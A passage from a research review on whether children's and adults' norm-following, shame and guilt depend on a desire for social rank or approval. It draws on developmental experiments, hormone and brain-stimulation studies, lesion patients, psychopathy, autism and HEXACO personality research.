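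Three-year-olds often told Max that it wasn't done that way, but rarely did in the control condition. Two-year-olds also objected more when Max made a mistake, though less explicitly, for example by ordering him to use the stick. In a second study, another 24 three-year-olds learned a game with building blocks, and Max then started building with the blocks. The children objected far more if he had said he was joining the game than if he had said he would rather build. They evidently understood that the rule applied only to someone who was playing.

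Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, question how much such protests reveal about a child's understanding of norms. A child who hears Max say he wants to dax, and then sees him fail, may only want to help, as she might tell someone his shoes are on the wrong feet. How much a child protests also depends partly on how willing she is to intervene at all. Rakoczy and colleagues found that children who had corrected Max's practical mistakes during the warm-up, such as forgetting a tool he needed, protested more in the games.

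The children may be enjoying their superiority over a puppet who doesn't know the game. Some evidence suggests that enforcing rules goes with dominance. *How to Dax?* (Paulus, 2017) describes an earlier study in which preschoolers who enforced rules more, on a broad measure that also covered other behaviour, had more control over toys and other resources, according to their teachers. Dominant children also tended to have weaker consciences. They may have used rules to get their own way, like a girl who objects to pushing in only when somebody pushes in front of her.

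Paulus tested 82 children, aged five on average, with two of the games Rakoczy and colleagues had used. How much a child protested was barely related to how much the others liked playing with her (the correlation was about .10 for explicit appeals to the rules). This is evidence against the idea that enforcing norms makes children better liked, but it doesn't contradict the earlier study, because being liked isn't the same as having rank.

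Other findings are harder to explain by a desire for rank. According to *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, five-year-olds protest when someone breaks a rule in a competitive game, even when they would benefit from the mistake. A child who mainly wanted to win would keep quiet. *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans* points out that children from about age three protest even when they aren't taking part, and talk about how "we" do things rather than what they want.

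Young children don't seem to follow norms only out of respect for adults. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, children aged three and a half chose items to use at a pretend tea party, then heard someone recommend others. They switched more often if the speaker said what people always use than if she said what she liked, whether she was an adult or a child. Even so, they followed the norm only 28 per cent of the time.

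### Embarrassment, pride and an audience

The psychologist Michael Lewis distinguishes two kinds of embarrassment. The first appears between 18 and 24 months, at about the age when children recognise themselves in a mirror, and requires only that a child notices people looking at her. A toddler may hide her face when a stranger admires her hat. The second kind involves falling short of a standard, and Lewis thinks it appears around the age of three, along with pride, shame and guilt. In an experiment he and two colleagues published in 1992, three-year-olds showed more pride after succeeding at hard tasks than at easy ones, and more shame after failing easy tasks than hard ones. They seemed to respond to the difficulty of the task without needing to know how other children had done.

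Children seem to care about approval before they judge their own performance. Stipek, Recchia and McClintic described three stages in *Self-Evaluation in Young Children* (1992). One-year-olds enjoyed making things happen but paid little attention to what an adult thought. At around two, children began to look up at the adult after a success and turn away after a failure. From about three, they increasingly reacted to the result itself, whatever the adult did. When children raced to finish a task, winners looked happier than losers only from about age three.

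Botto and Rochat (2018) tested more directly how children respond to an audience, in experiments with 144 children aged 14 to 24 months. In one, an experimenter showed a toddler two remote controls for a toy robot. She acted pleased when she pressed one and dismayed when she pressed the other. The toddlers used the first more while she watched, and the second more when she had turned away. They may have wanted her approval or feared a scolding, but there was no rival for them to outrank.

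By five, children also care what their peers see. Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012) gave five-year-olds a chance to steal a sticker from an absent child, or to give one up for him. The children stole less when another child was watching, and tended to give more. Chimpanzees in a similar test with food behaved the same whether or not a groupmate could see them. Chimpanzees compete hard for rank, so if the result is right, competing for rank isn't enough to make an animal look after its reputation for fairness. But the chimpanzees may have thought that a groupmate had no reason to care what they did.

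The age at which children start judging themselves against their peers depends on how researchers test them. Diane Ruble and colleagues (1980) found that children under about seven made little use of other children's results when rating their own ability. But Rhodes and Brickman (2008) found that preschoolers rated themselves lower after hearing that a child of the other sex had done better. By eight or so, just writing about their peers can strengthen children's wish to be superior.

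Children form hierarchies long before that. *Children and Adults Use Physical Size and Numerical Alliances in Third-Party Judgments* notes that even toddlers do so among themselves. But a boy can end up at the top of the playgroup because he wants every toy and is strong enough to take it, without thinking about his position. In *Social dominance orientation emerges in early childhood independent of parental socialization*, Dolan (2025) reports research which found that some five-year-olds already favour inequality between groups, which is also different from wanting to rank above one's friends.

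### What follows from the order

In infant studies, children recognise some forms of rank a year or more before anyone has seen them enforce a norm. This is evidence against a simple "norms first" account, in which children learn their group's rules and only then understand who ranks above whom. It doesn't support the opposite account, in which the desire for rank comes first and produces norm-following, because the earliest sign that children want to come out ahead appears at about three, no earlier than their first protests at a broken rule. That sign is also ambiguous, since a child who loses a race may be unhappy that the adult is smiling at somebody else, not about losing.

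Children show sensitivity to other people's reactions before they show norm-following or a desire for rank. We would expect this order if approval drove both, but it is weak evidence because one ability can precede another without causing it, as crawling precedes talking. The tests also differ in difficulty. A toddler can show that she cares about an audience by pressing a button, but to compare herself with her classmates, a child has to remember several results and draw a conclusion about herself. She might want to be the best for years before she can make that comparison.

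An early ability doesn't have to be innate, either. Newborns prefer their mother's voice because they have heard it in the womb. Thomsen and colleagues accept that a ten-month-old may have learned from older siblings that the bigger child usually gets the toy, but they argue that she must already have some idea of conflicting goals to apply this to a pair of blocks. *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions* cites a study in which infants of 12 to 15 months had stronger expectations of fair sharing if they had a sibling. The researchers on the toddler study differ in emphasis. In Medical Xpress' *Toddlers prefer winners—but avoid those who win by force* (2018), Lotte Thomsen suggests that the basic social motives may be part of human nature, since toddlers have had so little time to acquire them. Ashley Thomas told MEL Magazine that two years is "fairly old"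 for developmental psychology.

A trait that appears late can still be innate. Boys, for example, grow beards in their teens without learning to. An innate status drive could likewise mature at seven, or at puberty, long after children had learned to follow norms for other reasons. In that case, their early norm-following wouldn't depend on the drive.

### Following the same children

Almost all of this evidence compares different children at different ages. To establish the order in which the motives appear, researchers would need to test the same children, perhaps 600, every three months from their first birthday to their sixth. They would also need a test for wanting rank that doesn't reward the child with attention. For example, a child could choose in private whether she and another child get three stickers each, or she gets two and the other child gets none. If she often chooses two,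 but takes three when there is no other child, she probably cares about how her share compares with the other child's.

At the same visits, the researchers could test sensitivity to approval with Botto and Rochat's remote controls, and see whether the child follows the rules of a new game when she thinks she is alone. They would have to give each test at least twice within a few days, because a study of order depends on dating each change in each child, and McMillan and colleagues warn that a measure that works well for a group of infants can be unreliable for any one of them. Sticker tests would be too hard for the youngest children, so the researchers would need a simpler version and some overlap between the two.

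If norm-following grows out of a desire for rank, few children should reliably follow rules in private before they are willing to give something up to be ahead, and those who become willing early should also start following rules early. If norm-following and the desire for rank both grow out of sensitivity to approval, that sensitivity at age two should predict both, even among children with equal language skills. If a large group of children followed and enforced norms for a year or more before showing any interest in being ahead, that would be strong evidence that norm-following can begin without that interest.

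The researchers could also assign nurseries at random to praise children either for improving or for beating the others. If children praised for improving became less willing to give something up to be ahead but followed rules just as often, their desire for rank would depend on what adults approved of, and their norm-following wouldn't depend on that desire.

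## Hormones, drugs and brain injuries that affect rank and conformity

Studies of children can show which motives appear first, but not whether two motives depend on the same circuit. To test that, researchers look for a drug, brain injury or other factor that changes one motive but not the other. A single such result may only mean that the test for the unchanged motive was insensitive, so the best evidence is a double dissociation, in which, for example, one drug reduces ambition but not shame and another reduces shame but not ambition.

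If some patients lost shame but kept the desire for prestige, and others showed the reverse, this double dissociation would rule out a completely shared circuit. Both could still depend on a single approval signal. Similarly, a television can lose its sound or its picture separately because they depend on partly separate components, but both need the aerial, and a broken aerial would remove them together.

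### Testosterone

Testosterone is linked to social rank in many animals, and in men it can rise during a competition and after a win. Many researchers now think it increases the desire for status rather than directly increasing aggression. If so, it should make men kinder when kindness brings respect.

In *Single-dose testosterone administration increases men's preference for status goods* (2018), Nave, Nadler and colleagues gave 125 men a skin gel containing 100 milligrams of testosterone, a typical daily dose for patients, and 118 men a placebo gel. Four hours later, the men compared pairs of clothing brands that differed more in social rank than in quality, such as Calvin Klein and Levi's. Testosterone shifted their preferences towards the higher-ranking brands by 0.18 standard deviations. The men also rated how much they liked goods described in terms of status, power or quality. Testosterone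 raised these ratings only when the description emphasised status, by 0.28 standard deviations. Nave and colleagues defined status as respect and admiration, and power as control over resources, so the hormone seemed to affect the desire for prestige specifically.

Both effects were small and only just statistically significant, and the men weren't spending their own money. *The Effect of Testosterone Administration and Digit Ratio (2D:4D) on Implicit Preference* reports no detectable effect of testosterone on what 64 men would pay for status goods, or on their automatic reactions to them. This study hardly counts against the original result, because a simple comparison of 64 men would detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations only about one time in five.

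The evidence that testosterone affects behaviour towards other people is also mixed. Dreher and colleagues (2016), in *Testosterone causes both prosocial and antisocial status-enhancing behaviors in human males*, injected 40 young men with testosterone or a placebo. Each man then accepted or rejected offers about how to divide some money, and after each decision he could pay to punish or reward the person who had made the offer. Men given testosterone punished more often. They also rewarded large offers more often and more generously. Dreher and colleagues interpret both as ways of gaining status, but the men given testosterone may instead have cared more about fairness.

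In the largest trial, reported in *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 men either a placebo or 11 milligrams of testosterone in a nasal gel, a dose that raises the amount in the blood by 60 to 80 per cent. None of their nine preregistered predictions held. For example, the proportion of men who chose to compete for their pay, rather than earn a fixed rate, was 1.9 percentage points higher with testosterone, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.1 points lower to 7.9 points higher. They also predicted that testosterone would make men less put off when giving to charity became more expensive, because costly generosity is more impressive and so should appeal to men who want status. Testosterone made no detectable difference to how men responded to the expense.

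Nave co-authored the large trial, which did not test status goods or paid punishment. The men also began their tasks half an hour after the dose, so the trial could have missed a slower effect. But it did measure how much men returned to a partner who had trusted them with money, which resembles the rewards in Dreher's experiment, and the dose did not change that amount. *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations* measured longer-term testosterone levels in the hair of 1,002 young adults. These levels did not predict how people behaved in similar games.

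One experiment suggests that testosterone might reduce concern for approval. In *Testosterone eliminates strategic prosocial behavior through impacting choice consistency in healthy males*, Kutlikova, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave 192 men a gel containing either 150 milligrams of testosterone or none. The men learned by trial and error which of two symbols paid out more often, sometimes earning money for themselves and sometimes for a charity. Some did this in private and others in front of two women introduced as representatives of a charity association. An audience normally makes people try harder for the charity, but testosterone eliminated this effect. The men given testosterone felt just as watched as the others, and the hormone did not impair learning itself.

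If testosterone makes men want status goods more and care less about an audience, the desire for status and the desire for approval can't be quite the same. But Liao and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which testosterone made men more willing to give to charity when strangers were watching. The theory that testosterone increases status-seeking can explain both results, because a man can seek status by impressing an audience or by refusing to be swayed by it. Nave and colleagues point out a similar problem in earlier research, where testosterone increased cooperation in one experiment and reduced it in another, and both sets of researchers attributed the result to status-seeking. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to find out beforehand which choice each man thinks would raise his status.

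*Testosterone Administration Reduces Lying in Men* reports that men given testosterone told fewer lies for money, even though nobody could catch them. This counts against the idea that the hormone promotes honesty only when honesty impresses people. If testosterone does make men care more about status, the result also shows that caring about status needn't weaken norm-following.

### Oxytocin

Oxytocin is a hormone involved in childbirth and social bonding. If people conform because they want to belong, oxytocin might make them conform more, particularly to their own group. Stallen, de Dreu and colleagues (2012), in *The Herding Hormone*, tested this by asking people to rate the attractiveness of unfamiliar images while they could see ratings from their own group and another group. According to The Atlantic, 34 people received oxytocin as a nasal spray and 35 received a placebo. When the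 two groups disagreed, people given oxytocin moved towards their own group's ratings, while people given the placebo favoured neither group.

Later results differ. *Oxytocin enhances implicit social conformity to both in-group and out-group opinions* (2015) reports that the hormone also increased conformity to out-group opinions. In *The Neuropeptide Oxytocin Enhances Information Sharing and Group Decision Making Quality*, De Wilde, Ten Velden and De Dreu (2017) found no evidence that oxytocin made people conform when deciding in groups of three. Groups given oxytocin talked more about facts that only one member knew, which people tend to leave out when under pressure to conform.

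*The Role of Oxytocin in Antisocial Personality Disorders* reviews 14 studies of oxytocin and conformity or compliance, which had conflicting results. In one, 139 people had to follow an arbitrary rule that cost them money, and they broke it more often after taking oxytocin. In another, 120 men won money by reporting their own coin tosses. Oxytocin made them less honest when they were competing and more honest when they weren't. The researchers counted both changes as greater conformity, reasoning that competition makes lying more acceptable. That makes it hard to say what result would have counted against the idea that oxytocin increases conformity.

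Oxytocin is also a poor tool for separating the desire to belong from the desire for rank. *Oxytocin Facilitates Social Learning by Promoting Conformity to Trusted Individuals* cites evidence that oxytocin can increase envy, which involves comparing oneself with others. Because oxytocin can increase both envy and conformity, its effects can't show that the two have different causes.

Loneliness may be a better test of whether belonging drives conformity. Haihambo, Layiwola and colleagues (2025), in *Loneliness and social conformity*, suggest that recently lonely people conform more because they want to reconnect, while those who have been lonely for years come to distrust others and conform less. Someone who moves to a new city would at first laugh at her colleagues' jokes to fit in, but might stop after three years without friends. This prediction doesn't depend on rank, but nobody has yet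 tested it by following the same people over time.

### Serotonin and animals that win

Serotonin is a chemical messenger that many antidepressants affect. *Neural mechanisms of social dominance* describes research in which dominant male vervet monkeys had about twice as much serotonin in their blood as subordinates. When researchers isolated a dominant male, within a day his level fell to about that of a subordinate, then rose again when he returned to his group. Having subordinates around therefore seems to raise serotonin in the blood, but the researchers didn't measure it in the brain.

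Serotonin can also affect rank. In another experiment, researchers removed the top male from each group of monkeys and gave some of the remaining males treatments that increase serotonin signalling. *The Neural Circuit Architecture of Social Hierarchy in Rodents and Primates* reports that monkeys given fluoxetine (the antidepressant Prozac) rose in rank. They also became friendlier and less aggressive, and the review suggests that they rose because their social skills had improved. They may not have wanted rank any more than before.

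The relationship between serotonin and rank depends on the species. *Serotonin Coordinates Responses to Social Stress* explains that in fish, both winners and losers show a burst of serotonin activity in the brain while establishing a hierarchy, but afterwards it stays high only in the subordinates. *Sex influences the effects of social status on socioemotional behavior* (2023) notes that studies of female rhesus monkeys may not apply to males. There is less research on people, but *Serotonergic Contribution to Boys' Behavioral Regulation* cites human studies that fit the monkey results, in which greater serotonin activity goes with less hostility and more well-controlled dominant behaviour.

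Researchers can control an animal's brain much more precisely than a person's. In 2017 Hailan Hu's laboratory in China put pairs of mice into opposite ends of a narrow tube, so that one had to back out. When the researchers activated certain cells in the prefrontal cortex, mice that usually backed out began to push forward and win. The circuit can therefore affect who wins, but a mouse may push harder because it is more persistent, not because it values high rank. The experiment also doesn't address prestige, since a defeated mouse gives way without admiring the winner.

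*Oxytocin homogenizes horse group organization* (2024) describes an experiment that used GPS to track groups of horses in large fields after they received oxytocin or salt water. As the title indicates, oxytocin made the organisation of the groups more uniform. Tracking the horses' positions can't show what they want, because two horses may stay close because they like each other, one is following the other, or both are nervous.

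### Stimulating the frontal lobes

Conformity may rely on the same general brain processes as learning from mistakes. *The neuroscience of social conformity* describes an experiment in which people rated faces, then saw a group's average rating. When the group disagreed with them, activity increased in a part of the medial frontal cortex that responds to conflict and decreased in the nucleus accumbens, a region associated with expecting reward. The larger these changes were, the more people shifted towards the group's ratings when they rated the faces again.

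In *Downregulation of the Posterior Medial Frontal Cortex Prevents Social Conformity* (2011), Klucharev, Munneke and colleagues tested whether the posterior medial frontal cortex helps cause conformity. They used magnetic pulses over the scalp to temporarily reduce its activity, then had people rate faces and see the group's opinion. These people changed their ratings less often, and by less, than people who received fake stimulation or stimulation of another region.

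However, the region isn't specific to social pressure. *Posterior medial frontal cortex and threat-enhanced religious belief* cites research in which using stimulation to reduce the region's activity also weakened a private tendency: after rejecting something they like, people tend to decide that they didn't like it much. The region may therefore detect many kinds of mismatch, including mismatches with a group. Someone could use the same signal to discover that she was wrong, that her friends disapproved or that she was losing face, so disabling it would reduce conformity whichever of these she cared about.

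Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Modulating the Activity of vmPFC Regulates Informational Social Conformity*, applied a weak electric current over a different region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and found that this affected how much participants conformed to other people's answers in a perceptual task. If one drug or type of stimulation affected this kind of conformity but not the desire for approval, and another did the reverse, that would help to separate the two. Existing experiments have not measured both.

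### Knowing a norm and noticing that one has broken it

The orbitofrontal cortex lies just above the eyes and overlaps with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Damage to this area can make people rude or overfamiliar while leaving their general intelligence intact. In *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Schneider and Koenigs (2017) trace research on such patients back to early case studies of profound personality changes.

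In *Orbitofrontal Cortex and Social Behavior*, Beer, John and colleagues (2006) compared four men with orbitofrontal damage, four patients with damage towards the side of the frontal lobes, and eight healthy people. A stranger asked each participant nine questions, including when they had last cried in front of someone, and told them they could skip any question. Judges who didn't know that any participants had brain damage found that the men with orbitofrontal damage revealed inappropriately intimate things. Yet these men knew as well as anyone else how much people usually tell strangers, and they thought they had behaved acceptably.

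Beer and colleagues then showed everyone a video of their own conversation. The men with orbitofrontal damage became more embarrassed, and their embarrassment rose more than the other participants' did. Changes in their amusement, fear, anger and disgust were no different from other people's. So they knew the norm and could still feel embarrassed, but during the conversation they apparently hadn't noticed that they were breaking it. The experiment was tiny, and Beer and colleagues acknowledge that seeing themselves on screen may have been enough to embarrass the men.

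This may also explain misplaced pride. In an earlier experiment by Beer and colleagues, published in 2003, patients with orbitofrontal damage teased strangers inappropriately and felt proud of it afterwards. Someone who wrongly thinks a stranger liked his teasing can feel proud of it and still care what other people think.

In frontotemporal dementia, parts of the frontal and temporal lobes gradually die. Sturm and colleagues (2008), in *Diminished Self-Conscious Emotional Responding in Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration Patients*, had 24 patients and 16 healthy people watch recordings of themselves singing karaoke. The patients showed less embarrassment and weaker bodily reactions, although their bodies responded normally when they squeezed a handgrip. Watching themselves had restored embarrassment in Beer's patients but did not in these patients, so they may have lost more than the ability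 to monitor themselves. They also showed less amusement, so the disease may have dulled several emotions rather than embarrassment alone.

Different injuries may disrupt norm-following in different ways. *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia* points out that people with damage confined to the orbitofrontal cortex still know social norms but struggle to change their behaviour when it stops being rewarded. They have this difficulty even in non-social laboratory tasks whose rules they can explain well. Such a person might keep telling a joke that no longer gets a laugh, whether he wants to be liked or admired.

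People still seem able to recognise rank after some of these injuries. Karafin, Tranel and Adolphs (2004), in *Dominance Attributions Following Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, asked 15 people with such damage to judge from photographs and film clips how dominant others were. Karafin and colleagues concluded that the damage doesn't necessarily impair these judgments, though it seemed to change how people made them. The researchers didn't ask the patients whether they wanted to be dominant or respected, which a test of the status drive would need to establish.

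### Praise, pay and rank in the scanner

Brain scans appear to offer a more direct test of whether rank and approval share a circuit. Three well-known experiments all found activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that is involved in reward:

- Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008) had people win money in a gambling task and, in a separate session, read what strangers supposedly thought of them. Money and flattering descriptions both activated the striatum.
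- Fliessbach and colleagues (2007) scanned pairs of men side by side while they estimated numbers of dots. When both answered correctly, a man's striatum responded less to the same payment if the other man received more.
- Zink and colleagues (2008) told people how well they were doing in a game compared with other players. Seeing a player who ranked above them activated the striatum more than seeing one who ranked below them, although the ranking did not affect anyone's earnings.

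The striatum responds to approval and rank, but also to food, money, music and many other things, so its activity doesn't show that the brain treats approval and rank as the same reward. Nor can researchers tell from this activity which reward someone is enjoying, or even whether she is enjoying one. In Zink's experiment, the striatum may have responded more to a superior player than to an inferior one simply because the superior player was more worth watching, since people presumably find it more pleasant to be ahead.

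Fliessbach's result doesn't have to be about rank either. Both men had done the same job correctly, so a man might dislike unequal pay because it was unfair, without caring whether he was above the other man.

Scanners also blur details because each point in a typical scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. Separate groups of cells for praise and rank could therefore appear as one spot. Even if the same cells responded to both, the signals could have started in different places. The approval signal that Byrnes proposes would come from the hypothalamus, which is so small and deep that ordinary scans show it poorly.

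Differences in brain activity are weak evidence too. *Understanding shame, guilt, embarrassment and pride* (2025) reviews research that links pride to reward regions, shame to the anterior cingulate cortex, and embarrassment to the insula and amygdala, with some overlap. These emotions differ in how pleasant and exciting they are, so they could produce different patterns even if a single concern for rank caused them all. The results can also be fragile. In *An fMRI study on the neural correlates of social conformity*, an apparent link between brain activity and conformity disappeared when the researchers excluded one unusual participant.

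### Psychopathy and autism

Psychopathy is a personality disorder typically marked by callousness, manipulation and little remorse. Clinicians often describe people with psychopathy as domineering, so they seem to desire rank without feeling shame. *Social rank, shame and anger in primary and secondary psychopaths* (Morrison and Gilbert, 2001) compared two kinds of patient in a secure hospital. Those with primary psychopathy, who are typically cold and unworried, saw themselves as relatively high in rank and reported little shame. Those with secondary psychopathy, who tend to be anxious and impulsive, felt inferior and reported more shame.

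Only primary psychopathy fits the pattern, and seeing oneself as high in rank isn't the same as wanting high rank. The patients also described themselves, and some may have been skilled liars. Even if they wanted to dominate others and felt no shame, this would show only that the desire for dominance can exist without shame. It would reveal little about prestige, because someone who gets his way by frightening people doesn't need them to admire him.

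Autism might provide the opposite case, in which people follow norms without caring much about reputation. For *Insensitivity to social reputation in autism* (2011), Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues asked about ten autistic adults and a similar number of non-autistic adults to make real donations to charity, alone and in front of an observer. The non-autistic adults gave more when someone was watching, but the autistic adults did not. The autistic adults performed better on an attention task when watched, so they evidently noticed the observer.

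Giving the same amount in private and in public suggests that people don't give only because others are watching. Autistic people can also understand norms well. James Blair reported in 1996 that autistic children could distinguish acts that hurt someone, such as hitting, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. But people can understand a norm without following it, and the donations don't show whether the participants wanted rank.

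Autistic people also vary a great deal. Cage and colleagues (2013) tested donations again and concluded, in *Reputation Management*, that autistic adults can manage their reputations but are less inclined to do so. Many autistic people describe making exhausting efforts to hide their autism, for example by rehearsing small talk or forcing eye contact. People who do this are hardly indifferent to what others think. Others may care just as much but not realise what would impress an observer.

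### The missing case

The table lists what is known about each group, along with the case that would most help someone designing a humanlike machine.

| Group | Desire for rank | Shame or embarrassment | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary psychopathy | Often seeks dominance | Low | Often breaks them |
| Orbitofrontal damage | Unknown | Can return when patients see themselves | Knows them but breaks them |
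| Frontotemporal dementia | Unknown | Reduced | Often breaks them |
| Autism | Unknown | Varies | Often understands them |
| Missing case | No desire for prestige | Normal | Follows them |

Psychopathy and autism do not demonstrate a double dissociation, because no study described here has established that autistic people have both less desire for rank and normal shame. The strongest evidence of separation is between parts of norm-following itself, since people can know a norm and be capable of embarrassment yet fail to notice that they are breaking it.

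The missing case would be someone who, after a stroke or while taking a drug, no longer wanted to be admired but still blushed when she forgot a friend's name and still hated to disappoint her mother. She would also have to keep her energy and her other interests, because depression or general apathy could remove ambition along with everything else. Such people might exist without doctors having noticed them, because a man who stops wanting a promotion but is otherwise as considerate as ever may never think to mention it, whereas one who starts insulting strangers after a head injury soon sees a neurologist.

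## People and societies with little status striving

Nobody has described a patient who lost the desire for prestige but kept a normal sense of shame, but healthy people vary a lot in how much they want status. If guilt, shame and norm-following all depended on that desire, people with little of it should be less scrupulous than others. For example, an accountant who turns down promotions and drives an old car should be more likely than her ambitious colleagues to falsify her expenses.

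### Honesty-Humility

The HEXACO model describes personality with six broad traits. Five roughly resemble the older Big Five traits, which include extraversion and conscientiousness. The sixth, Honesty-Humility, has four facets. The table pairs the definitions in *The correlation of honesty-humility and learning goals with academic cheating* with sample statements from *The Light vs. Dark Triad of Personality*, slightly reworded.

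| Facet | What high scorers are like | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | Genuine with other people | I wouldn't pretend to like someone to get favours |
| Fairness | Avoid fraud and corruption | I would never take a bribe, even a very large one |
| Greed avoidance | Uninterested in wealth, luxury and signs of high status | Having a lot of money isn't especially important to me |
| Modesty | Unassuming | I want people to know I'm important (high scorers disagree) |

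The first two facets are about honesty, while greed avoidance and modesty are largely about not wanting money or status. Psychologists combine the four because they tend to occur in the same people. According to *Assessing the Power of the HEXACO to Predict Professional Burnout*, the adjectives that describe low scorers include "sly" and "deceitful" but also "boastful" and "pompous", which is the opposite of what we would expect from the accountant example.

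*Examining Equity Sensitivity* describes people who score low on Honesty-Humility as often driven to attain high status, but agreeing that one wants people to know one is important itself lowers the score. A negative correlation between Honesty-Humility and a scale of status-seeking is therefore partly built into the definition. Because the score also includes honesty, a scrupulous but rather vain person can still get a respectable total.

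Someone can apparently be modest and still know what impresses other people. Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2023), in *Status-impact assessment*, asked 815 people in India and 822 in the United States how various acts and traits, such as being a good dancer or failing at a group task, would affect their own status. People high in Honesty-Humility agreed more closely than others with their peers' ratings, and so did people who wanted status more. But conscientious people also agreed more closely with their peers, so the result may partly reflect how carefully participants read the questions.

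### Sharing with someone who can't object

In the dictator game, one player divides money with another, who has to accept whatever she gets. This makes it a good test of fairness without fear of retaliation. Earlier work on the HEXACO traits had relied on hypothetical choices, so Hilbig, Glöckner and Zettler, in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, used decisions with real consequences for the participants and others. Honesty-Humility consistently predicted how prosocially people divided things.

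Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, combined 770 studies of personality and economic games. The overall correlation between Honesty-Humility and prosocial behaviour was .20, one of the three largest among 51 traits. It varied with what the other player could do. (These correlations include a correction for measurement error.)

| Decision | Correlation with Honesty-Humility |
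|---|---|
| Dividing money when the other person has no say | .26 |
| Returning money to someone who trusted you with it | .22 |
| Cooperating in a social dilemma, such as paying into a common fund | .18 |
| Trusting someone else with money | .11 |
| Offering a division that the other person can reject | .09 |
| Accepting someone else's offer | .02 |

The trait matters most when a player could exploit someone without being punished. It matters less when the other person can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing, because then even a selfish player has a reason to be fair.

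A correlation of .26 is modest. If both scores followed bell curves, about 58 of every 100 people with above-average Honesty-Humility would give an above-average amount, compared with 42 of those below average. The correlation is also not very surprising, since people who say they are fair could be expected to divide money fairly.

Scales without honesty items avoid that overlap. Thielmann and colleagues found that giving in the dictator game correlated negatively with greed (−.15), narcissism (−.16) and a trait concerned with power (−.16). In social dilemmas, competitive people cooperated less (−.13). The effects are small, but they are all the opposite of what we would expect if people were generous because they wanted rank. Rank-seekers may save their generosity for an audience, but that doesn't explain why people with less interest in power give at least as much as those with more when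 there is no audience to impress.

### Guilt and shame in modest people

In 2011 the psychologist Taya Cohen and colleagues published the Guilt and Shame Proneness scale, or GASP. This questionnaire describes everyday misdeeds, such as keeping the extra change when a shop assistant makes a mistake, and asks people how likely they would be to react in a certain way. Two of its four parts measure guilt, one as feeling bad about what one did and the other as wanting to put it right. The other two measure shame, one as thinking badly of oneself and the other as wanting to hide or withdraw.

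People with higher Honesty-Humility tended to score higher on guilt and on thinking badly of themselves, but not on the urge to withdraw, which is the part of shame that most resembles a defeated animal's submission. Guilt and thinking badly of oneself were also associated with making fewer unethical decisions, while withdrawal was not. So honest, unpretentious people seem to feel at least as much guilt as everyone else, and a good deal of the kind of shame that involves thinking badly of oneself.

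This is the most direct evidence on whether people with weak status motives keep the moral emotions, and it suggests that they do. But the scales overlap here too. Someone who would never take a bribe will expect to feel bad about keeping extra change given by mistake, and that could produce the whole correlation even if modesty had nothing to do with guilt. Researchers could check by leaving out sincerity and fairness and correlating guilt only with the statements about wealth, importance and special treatment. The result would be much more convincing if people who don't want to be important still reported as much guilt as others.

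Guilt also seems to matter more than shame for how people treat each other. In the meta-analysis by Thielmann and colleagues, guilt-proneness correlated at .22 with prosocial behaviour, and shame-proneness at .07. Economic games may exaggerate this difference, though, because players are usually anonymous and have little to hide.

### Wanting to be feared, admired or in charge

Honesty-Humility doesn't distinguish between kinds of status. In *The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives*, Suessenbach, Loughnan and colleagues (2019) wrote separate scales for three desires: to make others do what one wants (dominance), to be admired and respected (prestige), and to take responsibility for a group and direct it (leadership). The three are somewhat correlated, so the researchers also estimated the effect of each with the other two held constant. The table gives those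 estimates for two measures of prosocial behaviour, in standard deviations.

| Motive | Helping, by people's own report | Money donated |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | −.17 | −.12 |
| Prestige | .09 | .04 |
| Leadership | .36 | .09 |

The donation study gave people a chance to gain prestige by giving. After a survey, 550 people could donate some of their £1.20 pay to a charity. They saw a fake, changing list of the fifteen most generous donors so far and could have their own names put on it. People who wanted prestige were somewhat more likely to give something, but this desire had no clear effect on how much people gave overall. In an anonymous dictator game with 250 people, those who wanted dominance gave less, while the desire for prestige again made no detectable difference.

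These results suggest that a designer could leave out the desire for dominance with no loss of kindness, and the desire for prestige with little loss. The desire to lead is the exception, since it was associated with helping. But people can presumably want to take responsibility for a group without wanting to be admired for it, as when someone organises the rota because nobody else will.

Other findings by Suessenbach and colleagues fit this view less well. Among 939 people, those who wanted prestige more also said they cared more about all five moral concerns on a questionnaire, including harm and fairness (correlations between .10 and .25), though they may have said so partly because it sounds good. More importantly, in a sample of 400, the desire for prestige correlated at about .55 with the fear of losing one's reputation, which is close to the fear of being shamed. People who care little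 about admiration may therefore feel as much guilt as others but less shame, at least of the kind that depends on what other people think.

A correlation of .55 between wanting prestige and fearing the loss of reputation leaves room for exceptions. If both scores follow bell curves, almost a fifth of the people in the lowest fifth for prestige would be more afraid than average of losing their reputation. Some would fall into this group only because the questionnaires are imprecise. The rest would be the closest thing we have to the missing case, people who don't much want to be admired but would hate to be disgraced. Researchers could retest the group a year later to screen out the errors, then see whether the remaining people blush, apologise and follow rules like everyone else.

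Even people with little status striving presumably want some admiration. People who eat little salt tend to have lower blood pressure, but someone who ate none would die. Similarly, guilt might need a small amount of concern for status and be unaffected by any more. Correlations among ordinary people can't rule that out, because all of them have some concern for status.

Differences in how strongly people feel a motive don't show that the motive has its own brain circuit, since some people may want prestige less only because of who they grew up with.

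### When modesty pays

Some people may be modest because modesty helps them gain status. In *Be careful what you wish for* (Choi and Anderson, 2024), 164 employees each rated three co-workers. The more a co-worker seemed to want status, the less the employee respected and admired them (standardised coefficient −0.12). A replication with 352 employees gave a coefficient of −0.14, and the effect was stronger for women than for men. In further experiments, people gave less status to a fictional colleague when they read that he was driven by a strong desire for it. The main reason seems to be that people who want status look selfish.

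An earlier study found the opposite, that people who seemed to want status got more of it. Choi and Anderson suggest this was because its measure of wanting status also counted wanting social approval. If they are right, people object to a colleague who wants to be looked up to but not to one who wants to be liked.

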